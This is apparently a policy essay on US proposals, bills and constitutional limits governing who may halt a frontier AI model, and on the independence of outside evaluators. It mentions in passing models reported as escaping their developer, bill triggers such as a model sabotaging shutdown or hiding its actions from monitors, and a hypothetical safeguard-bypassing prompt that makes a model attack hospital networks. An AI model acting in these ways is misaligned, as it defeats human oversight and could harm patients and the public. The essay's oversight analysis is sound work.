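A captured examiner may stop asking about certain subjects, or accept exceptions to her access until they cover everything important, without ever writing anything false. Outsiders can look for this by comparing what she asked for with what she got, so a report that doesn't describe its own limits deserves suspicion. Apollo insisted on the right to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI so that outsiders could make this comparison.

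Commercial ties between an evaluator and a developer are another warning sign. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, once the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, as an evaluator. The two companies also have a business partnership to help clients use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it benefits if customers trust Claude.

Friendships between auditors and developers' staff are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR is too small to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's record so far is evidence of independence. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and it raised commitments of about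 $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need developers' money to survive, though it still needs their permission for inside access.

Employees may also become afraid to speak to the examiner. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and one of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about speaking out. If staff stop talking, the examiner learns less, even under the same contract.

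The way a developer treats an examiner after a harsh report is usually the best evidence of how independent its examiners can be. If the developer shortens the examiner's next visit, narrows her questions or replaces her with a firm that has never criticised anyone, other examiners will notice that criticism can lose them access or work.

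## Who decides and how the decision can be challenged

An examiner's report does not halt a model unless someone acts on it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, members of Congress and several advocacy groups published plans for who that should be. Most of them want outsiders to examine the most capable models, but they disagree about who may order a halt, how much evidence that should require, and whether a judge should hear the case before the model goes offline or weeks afterwards.

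### Four plans compared

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and would only have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

Anthropic published its framework eight days later. It gives lawmakers several options to combine as they like. In one of them, a government agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

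- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment, or the evaluator, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards in place.

Lawmakers could let the agency impose remedies itself or require it to ask a court for them except in emergencies. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a dangerous release (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026).

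The other two plans are House bills from July. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. A news story on Lieu's website, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, allowing the homeland security secretary to act only after an incident such as a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from its monitors, or killing at least ten people through unintended behaviour.

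Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, so details may change. The table uses the July text.

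| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | The developer | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger | None, since nobody can order a halt | One of four listed violations | A serious incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
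| Deadline, and what happens when it passes | Congress would set one for CAISI; the developer may then release | Length left open; an emergency remedy ends unless a court upholds it in time | Five days to answer the developer's petition; silence means refusal | 30 days to rule after a hearing request; without a final order, the halt ends within 45 days |
| Remedy | Recommendations and publicity | Fines, a bar on further releases, limits on models in use | Anything from suspending some accounts to a shutdown | Full or partial suspension of training, release or internal use |
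| Review | No halt to review | Expedited court review | The same secretary, then a federal appeals court | A hearing under the same secretary, then a federal court once the order is final |
| Expiry | No halt to expire | For emergency remedies only | None | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable orders of up to 90 days |

The FRONTIER Act includes versions of the time limit, disclosure and court review that the Center for American Progress asked for, although the court review comes late.

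Other proposals focus on the work that comes before a decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government check developers itself at first and hand the work to approved private firms as a market develops, while always keeping the authority to act.

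### What the government has to prove

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be for a new model. The developer wins an unclear case if officials bear the burden, but the model stays off the market if the developer must prove that it is safe, as a drug company must for a new medicine.

The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the commerce secretary to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports his order. The bill doesn't define "adequate", and the secretary himself or a hearing officer he picks decides whether he has met the standard. The advantage shifts to the government in court, where the judge can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The developer couldn't win just by showing that the secretary was probably wrong.

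The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify who has to prove that an incident occurred. In a lawsuit, the side that brings the case normally has to prove it, so Anthropic's court option would put the burden of proof on the agency unless Congress provided otherwise.

The strength of evidence needed to halt a model should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose again that 5% of models are unsafe and that a test flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. A flagged model is then only about 30% likely to be unsafe, so a judge who required danger to be more likely than not could not halt it. But if missing an unsafe model does 20 times as much harm as halting a safe one, a halt makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance rises to about 77%, which meets both standards.

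That supports a low standard for the first days of a halt and a higher one later, when officials have had time to run another test. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this. The secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" for a provisional order, but a final order requires a written finding with the facts and his main reasons. He has to show a material risk of catastrophe, not that one will probably happen.

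One clause gives the secretary an incentive not to publish methods for assessing such risks. If he has published them, he must apply them and attach a technical assessment to his finding, but otherwise he doesn't need an assessment. A deadline for publishing the methods, like the six-month deadline for the hazard scale, would fix this.

### When a deadline passes

Any plan that sets a deadline for review has to specify what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company may proceed if CAISI doesn't respond, which Khan says "inverts the usual precautionary logic". She also sees a respectable reason for the design, since it avoids placing a single government censor between a company and its customers.

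Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary hasn't answered after five days, the request counts as refused. This at least gives the developer a definite outcome, but the secretary faces no consequence for ignoring the request.

Under the FRONTIER Act, if the secretary never rules on a request for a hearing, his provisional order lapses 45 days after he served it. This seems the best of the three for an order already in force, because the official who wants the halt has to justify it.

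Review before release is harder because either the agency or the developer can cause the delay. An understaffed agency could keep a harmless model off the market for months if its silence counted as refusal, while a developer could hand over its model late and wait for time to run out if silence counted as approval. American merger law offers a sensible compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. If officials ask for more information, a new waiting period starts only when the companies have supplied it. To block the deal, officials generally have to go to court. A similar rule for CAISI would work well with Khan's suggestion of a limited extension.

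The two House bills also differ in how a halt ends. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. To continue the halt after 90 days, he must make a new finding based on the facts at that time. He can renew the order as often as he likes, so a halt could last for years, but it ends if he doesn't renew it.

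An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. This is a particular problem because a past incident triggers the order, so a developer can't remove the grounds for it by showing that its model is no longer dangerous. The bill does require the secretary's order to be proportionate to the incident, which a developer could use to argue against an old order, but adding an end date would be much simpler.

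### Ordering a halt or asking a judge

An agency that can order a halt itself can act faster than one that must sue and wait for a judge to agree, but the developer then has to go to court to undo the order. A provisional order is meant to combine speed with outside review by taking effect at once and lapsing unless another body confirms it within a set time.

In one of Anthropic's options, the agency could impose an emergency remedy but would have to withdraw it after a set period unless a court upheld it. The FRONTIER Act's "provisional order" is provisional in a weaker sense, because no other body has to uphold it. The secretary issues the provisional order, runs the hearing and signs the final order. He has to consult an under secretary for AI security, whom he appoints, but he doesn't have to follow her advice.

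The FRONTIER Act also bars courts from reviewing the secretary's provisional order until he has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. He could therefore halt a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never defend it before a judge. He couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts, and a developer can shorten the limit to about 37 days by requesting a hearing immediately. But the halt of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar halt could still begin and end under a provisional order.

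By comparison, when a federal judge issues an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires after 14 days and can be extended once for good cause. There seems to be little reason to give a cabinet member three times as long.

The best argument for a longer period is that the evidence is technical. A judge with only a week to learn about jailbreaks might lift a justified order, particularly if the developer's experts are better than the government's. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the government can often correct this mistake by coming back with a second test, but published weights can't be recalled. Congress could require a court ruling within two weeks in ordinary cases. When the developer wants to publish weights, the order could stay in force until the court rules, however long that takes.

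An order also needs penalties that deter people from ignoring it. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $10 million a day is small for the largest companies, but anyone who wilfully violates an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably deter executives more than either bill's fines.

### Evidence the developer can't see

In June, Anthropic had to answer a concern that the government had described only verbally. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the secretary to give the developer, at the hearing, all the information he relied on when he issued the order. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such requirement.

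The FRONTIER Act's rule makes no exception for classified information, although the bill lets the secretary send it to Congress in a classified annex. Officials would be reluctant to hand intelligence reports to a company with thousands of employees. They might leave the intelligence out of the official reasons and rely on weaker public evidence, so the developer would be arguing against a case that wasn't the real basis for the decision. Or they might claim that other secrecy laws override the bill.

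Congress addressed this problem for criminal trials in a 1980 law, which lets federal judges allow prosecutors to replace a secret document with a summary if the summary gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make his defence. For AI, the bill could give the developer an unclassified summary, let a few of its lawyers and engineers with security clearances read the rest, and let the judge see everything. It should also bar the secretary from relying on anything the judge hasn't seen.

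Larkfield needs some of the evidence to fix its model as well as to argue its case. If a certain prompt gets Wren to attack hospital networks, the company has to see that prompt to repair its safeguards. It makes sense to keep the prompt from the public, but withholding it from Larkfield leaves the model dangerous for longer. Officials may have good reasons to hide how they learned of a flaw, such as through a spy or a wiretap, but they will rarely have a good reason to hide the flaw itself from the company that has to fix it.

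### A safeguard failure on day three

Suppose Larkfield releases Wren to the public, keeping the weights on its own servers. On day 3, an outside researcher finds a prompt that bypasses the safeguards and can make Wren break into hospital networks. She reports it to Larkfield and the government. Nobody has used it in an attack yet, and nobody knows how reliably it works.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary decides that there is no time for notice and serves a provisional order on day 4. The bill allows him to limit the order to cybersecurity tasks, but he suspends the whole model to be safe. Larkfield asks for a hearing on day 5. The secretary has until day 35 to rule, and on that day he upholds the order and makes it final. Larkfield can take its ordinary legal objections to a judge only after that. The judge has to set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The final order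 runs until day 125 unless someone lifts it.

Larkfield may get the order lifted sooner by fixing the problem. If it has a new classifier ready on day 16 and asks the secretary to lift the order, he must answer by day 30.

Now suppose that the agency has to sue but can act first in an emergency. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify how long the emergency remedy may last, so this example uses 14 days. The agency issues its order and files its lawsuit on day 4. Larkfield's engineers and the government's testers present their evidence to a judge, and if she hasn't upheld the order by day 18, Wren goes back online.

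Anthropic's option of limiting the agency to listed violations would slow this down, because a stranger's discovery isn't on the list. The agency would have to wait until the developer or its evaluator found a significant risk. If that took a week, Wren would stay available until about day 11.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI tested Wren before release and missed the flaw. On day 4 it recommends that Larkfield switch off Wren's hacking abilities. If Larkfield agrees, this could be the fastest and least disruptive of the three designs, because nobody has to write an order or prepare for a hearing. If Larkfield thinks the flaw is trivial, Wren stays online and CAISI can do nothing more. A hospital that is attacked can sue afterwards.

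| | If the flaw turns out to be minor | If the flaw is as bad as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order by a department | The secretary errs by halting Wren. He can correct himself at any time; a judge can correct him only after a final order, here on day 35 | The secretary errs if he does nothing. Nobody can make him act |
| Agency that must sue but can act first | The agency errs by halting Wren. The judge can correct it by day 18 | The agency errs if it does nothing, and nobody can make it act. The judge errs if she lifts the order; an appeals court can correct her |
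| Examiner without a veto | CAISI errs by raising the alarm. Larkfield can ignore the advice and explain why in public | Larkfield errs by leaving Wren online. No outsider can correct it before someone gets hurt |

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't help on day 3, because no incident has happened. Even if criminals then used the prompt, that might not count as an incident, because most of those the bill lists involve a model misbehaving on its own rather than a person misusing it.

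On these assumptions, the agency that must sue does best. It stops Wren as quickly as the department does, and someone outside the agency checks the decision 17 days sooner. This result depends on the 14-day limit I assumed for the court, and most of the advantage would disappear with a 45-day limit.

None of the designs deals well with an official who should act and doesn't. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. If a private examiner licensed under the Act finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers, she must refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary has no deadline for responding. Congress could leave him free to refuse but require a signed, written reply within, say, three days, with a copy to the committees that oversee him.

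The examiner would also regularly review the largest developers, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they don't, she can recommend changes, and the developer must publish a summary of her findings and a redacted copy of her report. But nobody can order a halt unless the danger is imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill lets companies with a strong incentive to release a high-risk model decide whether to do so. Supporters could reply, probably correctly, that a broader trigger would turn the emergency power into a licensing system. Whether that is a reason to reject a broader trigger depends on how many seriously dangerous models one expects to pose no imminent danger.

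### Closing off the older powers

A new procedure won't help developers much if officials can avoid it. In June, members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic's models (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by one of the bill's sponsors, describes the bill's emergency power as the only way the federal government could impose restrictions on the grounds that power covers. This limit would apply to the president and every federal agency and employee. Any other restriction on those grounds would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

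Because of the words "on these grounds", the clause covers only actions that officials take wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited the danger of foreign military intelligence getting the models. Commerce could send the same letter again and say it had nothing to do with catastrophe, and a judge would have to work out the real reason. Officials would therefore have more freedom to use other laws if they claimed a danger smaller than catastrophe. It would be safer for the clause to cover every restriction based on what a model can do or who may use it, with listed exceptions such as ordinary sanctions.

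The clause also protects only frontier models, which the bill defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a model were trained with fewer, neither the new power nor the protection from the old powers would apply to it, however capable it was.

### What happens to state law

Many companies mainly want Congress to preempt state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that federal legislation should build on the laws of the large states that have already acted, which would make it easier to establish a single national system. Its blueprint would then override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expects years of lawsuits over where those risks end and ordinary consumer protection begins.

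Anthropic's June framework is much more cautious. It opposes preemption unless Congress enacts a system at least as strong as its toughest measures. Even then, under the framework, federal law should displace state rules only on the specific subjects Congress has taken over, courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states, and following federal rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

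The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover these same subjects. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and decide which AI systems their own governments buy. Their attorneys general could also request federal reports and sue companies that broke the bill's disclosure or audit rules.

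The drafting leaves several problems:

- The bill sets no later start date for preemption, but a large developer would have at least a year to publish its federal safety framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might lose its rules that day and the federal replacement might not begin until March 2028.
- It is unclear what "new" means. Illinois could argue that obligations it enacted before the bill are not new.
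- The ban covers rules for developers of any AI model, while the federal duties cover only frontier models. A state that wanted audits for Finch, the imaginary small company with a dangerous model, would be unable to require them, and no federal audit would replace them.
- A state ban on releasing certain dangerous models isn't obviously about disclosure, audits or reporting, so it might survive. The bill could end up removing the states' audits while leaving open the possibility of fifty separate powers to halt.

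ARI also criticizes the preemption for having no end date. A clause that revived state laws after, say, five years would give Congress a reason to check whether the federal system worked. Companies regularly plan around expiring tax provisions, so it would be a weak objection for them to say that they can't plan around rules that may expire.

The July bill is already a compromise. It displaces less state law than its predecessor, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass that draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The AI Kill Switch Act has no general preemption clause.

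### Do the companies' plans favour the companies?

Critics say the rules OpenAI and Anthropic propose would be too heavy for newcomers. OpenAI's blueprint promises not to lock today's industry structure into law, but Khan calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered". A startup would have to start paying for the blueprint's audits and evaluations just as it catches up with the leaders. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 2% for one with $500 million.

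The usual reply to concerns about what audits would cost small companies is that they would be exempt. This answers most of the objection, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford an audit. But it depends on where Congress sets the threshold for exemption and who pays for the audits, and OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither.

The other charge is that the rules would be too light on the companies proposing them. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's October draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. He also worries that passing a weak bill now would block a stronger one later. Neely credits Anthropic for a test that a court can enforce, but notes that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

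The figures in Anthropic's draft, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, are poor evidence for this even though they sound very permissive, because the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 use almost the same ones. The bigger difference is that Anthropic's draft would make Commerce go to a judge, while the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act alone. If Anthropic's draft also took away the export powers that Commerce used in June, Hashim's comparison with today's law would be right, at least for an emergency in which a judge took several days to rule.

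Anthropic benefits from involving a judge, as the June order showed, but anyone who thinks that order was a mistake has the same reason to want one involved. Anthropic has also proposed measures that would hurt it, including fines that grow with worldwide revenue. OpenAI's plan fits its own interests more closely, because it would have Congress remove state laws and would give no federal official the power to stop a release. OpenAI can fairly answer that it wants to keep companies liable for severe harm, and that CAISI isn't ready for more responsibility.

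A clause that suits Anthropic may still be a good one, so motive is little more than a reason to read the definitions carefully. It would help if Congress had enough technical staff to write its own first draft.

### Where Congress stands in December 2026

None of these plans is law. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

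The Senate has moved no faster. In September, opponents there blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board and given it 45 days' access to models. Senators were also negotiating the draft that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models.

On 19 November, the same day as Trahan's revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They still have to turn the outline into a bill.

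Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills, which will expire when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but the committees will have to start again, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. Until one becomes law, a developer that gets another letter from the Commerce Department will have the same options that Anthropic had in June.

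## What US constitutional law allows when the power is divided

On 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Congress had used such protection for decades to keep regulators somewhat independent of the White House. Anyone who wants to divide the power to halt AI models now has to do it another way.

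### The end of the protected commission

The Court had allowed the protection since Humphrey's Executor v. United States in 1935. President Roosevelt had dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, although the law permitted removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The justices unanimously sided with Humphrey's estate, reasoning that the commission did not exercise executive power because its work resembled that of a legislature or a court. In Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), the Court refused to extend the protection to an agency with a single director but left it in place for commissions.

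Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic FTC commissioner in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court sided with him by six votes to three and overruled Humphrey's Executor. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency enforcing a law against private parties "exercises executive power—no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who run it.

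Roberts relied partly on Hamilton's argument that voters need one person to blame. He also thought a commission free of the president's control often becomes more obedient to Congress. This fits Barkow's account of companies lobbying the legislators who control a regulator's budget. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

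The majority called three of the FTC's powers executive: making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies in federal court. An AI commission would use all three if it wrote a safety standard, ordered Larkfield to withdraw Wren and sued when Larkfield refused. Congress can still create such a commission, but the president could dismiss any member who voted against his wishes.

When the Court finds a removal protection unlawful, it has usually struck out that clause and left the agency's powers in place. If Congress ignores the ruling and gives a commission sweeping powers because it trusts the commission's independence, a court might then put those powers under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power had it known this would happen. He also thought a president would probably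 veto any attempt to take the power back. A careful bill would therefore include a fallback, such as requiring a judge's approval to halt a model if a court strikes down the protection.

### Who can still be independent of the president

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration hadn't let her argue her case. *A President Unbound* explains that the Court formally upheld a preliminary injunction. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history. Either way, the decision offers little help with AI, because the justices compared the Fed to the national banks of the early republic and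 an AI regulator has no such predecessor.

Congress has more room to create bodies that gather information. The Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. Congress could probably set up an examiner in its own branch, like the Government Accountability Office, and let her publish her findings. The president couldn't dismiss her for an unwelcome report.

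Her right to see a developer's models would be less secure. Elsewhere in the opinion, Roberts calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive". Whether an investigation counts as executive probably depends on its purpose. Testing Wren to advise Congress looks like legislative work, while inspecting Larkfield for violations looks like enforcement. A congressional committee could subpoena the evidence for her, but Larkfield could resist, causing long delays.

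The ruling also leaves open whether Congress can protect judges outside the regular federal judiciary, such as those of the Tax Court. Jed Shugerman, a law professor and sharp critic of the decision, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) that Congress may also be able to protect administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies and whose superiors answer to the president. He points out that, one day after Slaughter, the Court left in place an injunction protecting the head of the Copyright Office. This is encouraging, but basing an emergency power on an unanswered question would be risky when ordinary federal judges already have life tenure.

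Shugerman and the Congressional Research Service both think the ruling raises doubts about ordinary civil servants' protection from dismissal. That matters for CAISI, whose testers need to be able to report inconvenient results without losing their jobs.

Congress can't give a private body the binding power to halt an AI model. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set binding terms for their competitors. A licensed AI auditor can report a danger and recommend a halt, but a public official should make the binding decision. States have more freedom because the federal limits on protecting officials from dismissal apply only to the federal executive. California could create an AI commission whose members the governor couldn't dismiss at will, if its own constitution allowed it and Congress hadn't overridden state law.

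### Voting rules as a substitute

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can still limit presidential influence over a commission by requiring Senate approval of members, a minimum number of members present for a decision, or more than a simple majority of votes.

Suppose a halt needs the votes of four of five commissioners. The president wants to stop Larkfield's model because he dislikes the company, but two commissioners refuse. He can dismiss them both, but the other three can't supply four votes, and he needs the Senate to approve replacements. (The law would have to rule out temporary appointments.)

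The same rule fails if the president wants to protect Larkfield. He can dismiss any two commissioners, and then nobody can halt Wren, however dangerous it is. Such a rule would work better for confirming a halt already in force than for issuing the first order.

### What a congressional override could be

Letting either house of Congress cancel a halt order by a vote is unconstitutional. It would be the simplest way to give Congress the final decision, which some people want.

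The leading case is INS v. Chadha (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, to stay in the United States. The House of Representatives then voted to cancel that decision, under a law that let either house do so. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a law that both houses approve and the president has the chance to veto. Within weeks, the Court applied the same rule to a veto by both houses acting without the president. Nearly 300 similar provisions had become law over 50 years, but the Court didn't treat that practice as a reason to allow them.

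Congress can't give the decision to an official it can remove, either. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Court considered a budget law that let the comptroller general, who heads what is now the Government Accountability Office, determine which spending cuts the president had to make. Congress could remove the comptroller general from office, so the Court held that he couldn't carry out an executive task. The comptroller general could investigate how Commerce handled Fable 5, but Congress couldn't give the office the power to order the model back online.

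Congress could therefore lawfully override the halt only by passing a new law. If the president supported the halt, he would probably veto that law, and overturning the veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Emergency powers show how hard this is. A 1976 law originally let Congress end a national emergency without the president's signature, but after Chadha, Congress replaced that procedure with one he can veto. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two thirds needed to overturn the veto.

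A better approach is to have the halt expire automatically. The original statute could limit an order to 60 days unless Congress passed a law extending it. Congress could then end the halt by doing nothing, without having to overcome a veto. A 1974 trade law uses this method for certain temporary import surcharges, which expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them. The drawback is that a dangerous model could return to the market because the Senate was occupied with other business.

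Congress could also speed up its own votes. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it cancel new agency rules without the Senate's usual delaying tactics, though the president can still veto the cancellation. That act doesn't cover an order to a single company, so an AI law would need its own fast-track procedure.

Congress could also order a halt by legislation, but this carries an additional risk. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. TikTok argued that the 2024 law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban was a bill of attainder, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed because it didn't consider the law a punishment. A law that named Wren would need similar evidence that Congress was responding to a danger rather than to Larkfield's politics.

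### One agency with several jobs

Letting one agency both investigate and judge a case is much easier to defend in court than a congressional veto. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and then planned to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that doing both jobs did not by itself deny him a fair hearing. It presumed that the board's members were honest, so Larkin had to show actual bias or an unacceptable risk of it.

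A commerce secretary who issues a provisional order against Wren could probably also preside over Larkfield's hearing. Larkfield would have a better case if the secretary had already announced the result. In 1970, the D.C. Circuit ordered the FTC to reconsider a case without its chairman because he had given a speech that appeared to prejudge it. In Williams v. Pennsylvania (2016), the Supreme Court held that a judge who, as a prosecutor, had approved seeking the death penalty against a defendant couldn't later sit on that defendant's case. Larkfield could cite that decision, but courts have generally been more tolerant of agencies.

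The Administrative Procedure Act's bar on investigators and prosecutors helping to decide a case, section 554(d) of title 5 of the US Code, adds some protection. But it has important gaps besides the exemption for agency heads:

- The section applies only when another statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing.
- It doesn't apply to applications for initial licences. If developers needed approval before releasing a model, the staff who tested Wren could also help decide whether to approve it.
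- Congress has exempted export controls from most of the act, so the section didn't apply to Lutnick's letter.

Congress can close each gap by writing the separation into the AI statute. It could also forbid the secretary who signs the first order from deciding the final case, a rule that fairness requires even though the Constitution probably doesn't.

Fines raise a different problem because the person fined may have a right to a jury trial. The Securities and Exchange Commission used its own hearing process to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the fine was meant to punish him and securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud, which juries have tried for centuries.

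If the government tried to fine Larkfield for lying about its test results, Larkfield would also have a strong claim to a jury. It is less clear whether a jury must decide fines for breaking a new safety rule that has no common-law counterpart. In a 1977 case on workplace safety, the Court let an agency impose such fines without a jury, and Jarkesy did not overrule it. A halt is different because courts have traditionally issued orders to stop an activity without a jury. This is another reason to let the agency order the halt but make it sue for the fine.

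### How judges will read the power

Until 2024, federal courts often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what such statutes mean. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court had already required clear permission from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

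Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that a system for approving AI models would meet that description, and they conclude that no agency has the authority to run one. The Defense Production Act, for instance, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and they think it gives the president a poor basis for keeping software off the market. By statute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where CAISI began, can set voluntary standards but cannot impose penalties.

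A halting statute should therefore list the actions it permits, such as suspending a hosted model or forbidding the publication of weights. Congress can still leave technical choices to experts. Loper Bright allows Congress to give an agency discretion expressly, and courts remain fairly willing to respect an agency's factual findings. If the statute expressly let the agency set the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, a judge would check whether the threshold was within the law and supported by evidence, without having to choose one herself.

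Federal rulemaking procedures could add months to the time it takes to write the standard. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. Together these could take up to eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. Approval of a new form for collecting information from companies can take up to 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures.

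Exempting thresholds from public comment entirely seems a mistake, because comments may be the first sign that an official has tailored a threshold to one company. Congress could let the agency put an urgent threshold into effect immediately, but require it to take comments afterwards and issue a final version within a few months. An order against an individual developer wouldn't need this procedure, since it isn't a general rule.

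### A hearing before or after the halt

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking someone's property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. To decide what process a company is due, courts weigh the company's interest, the chance of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest and the burden of providing those safeguards.

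Larkfield would point to Bell v. Burson (1971), which Mark and Scher discuss. Georgia suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without asking whether he might have been at fault. The Supreme Court held that the state should have given him a hearing on that question first. A company that loses its main product has at least as much at stake as a driver who loses his licence.

The government would point to cases of urgent danger, such as a 1908 case in which the Court allowed Chicago to seize food that officials considered unfit to eat without first giving the owner a hearing. Mark and Scher think courts would accept a similar approach to an AI model that posed an imminent danger. That seems right for the first few days, especially if somebody had found a way to use Wren against hospitals, but the argument is weaker for delaying the hearing for months.

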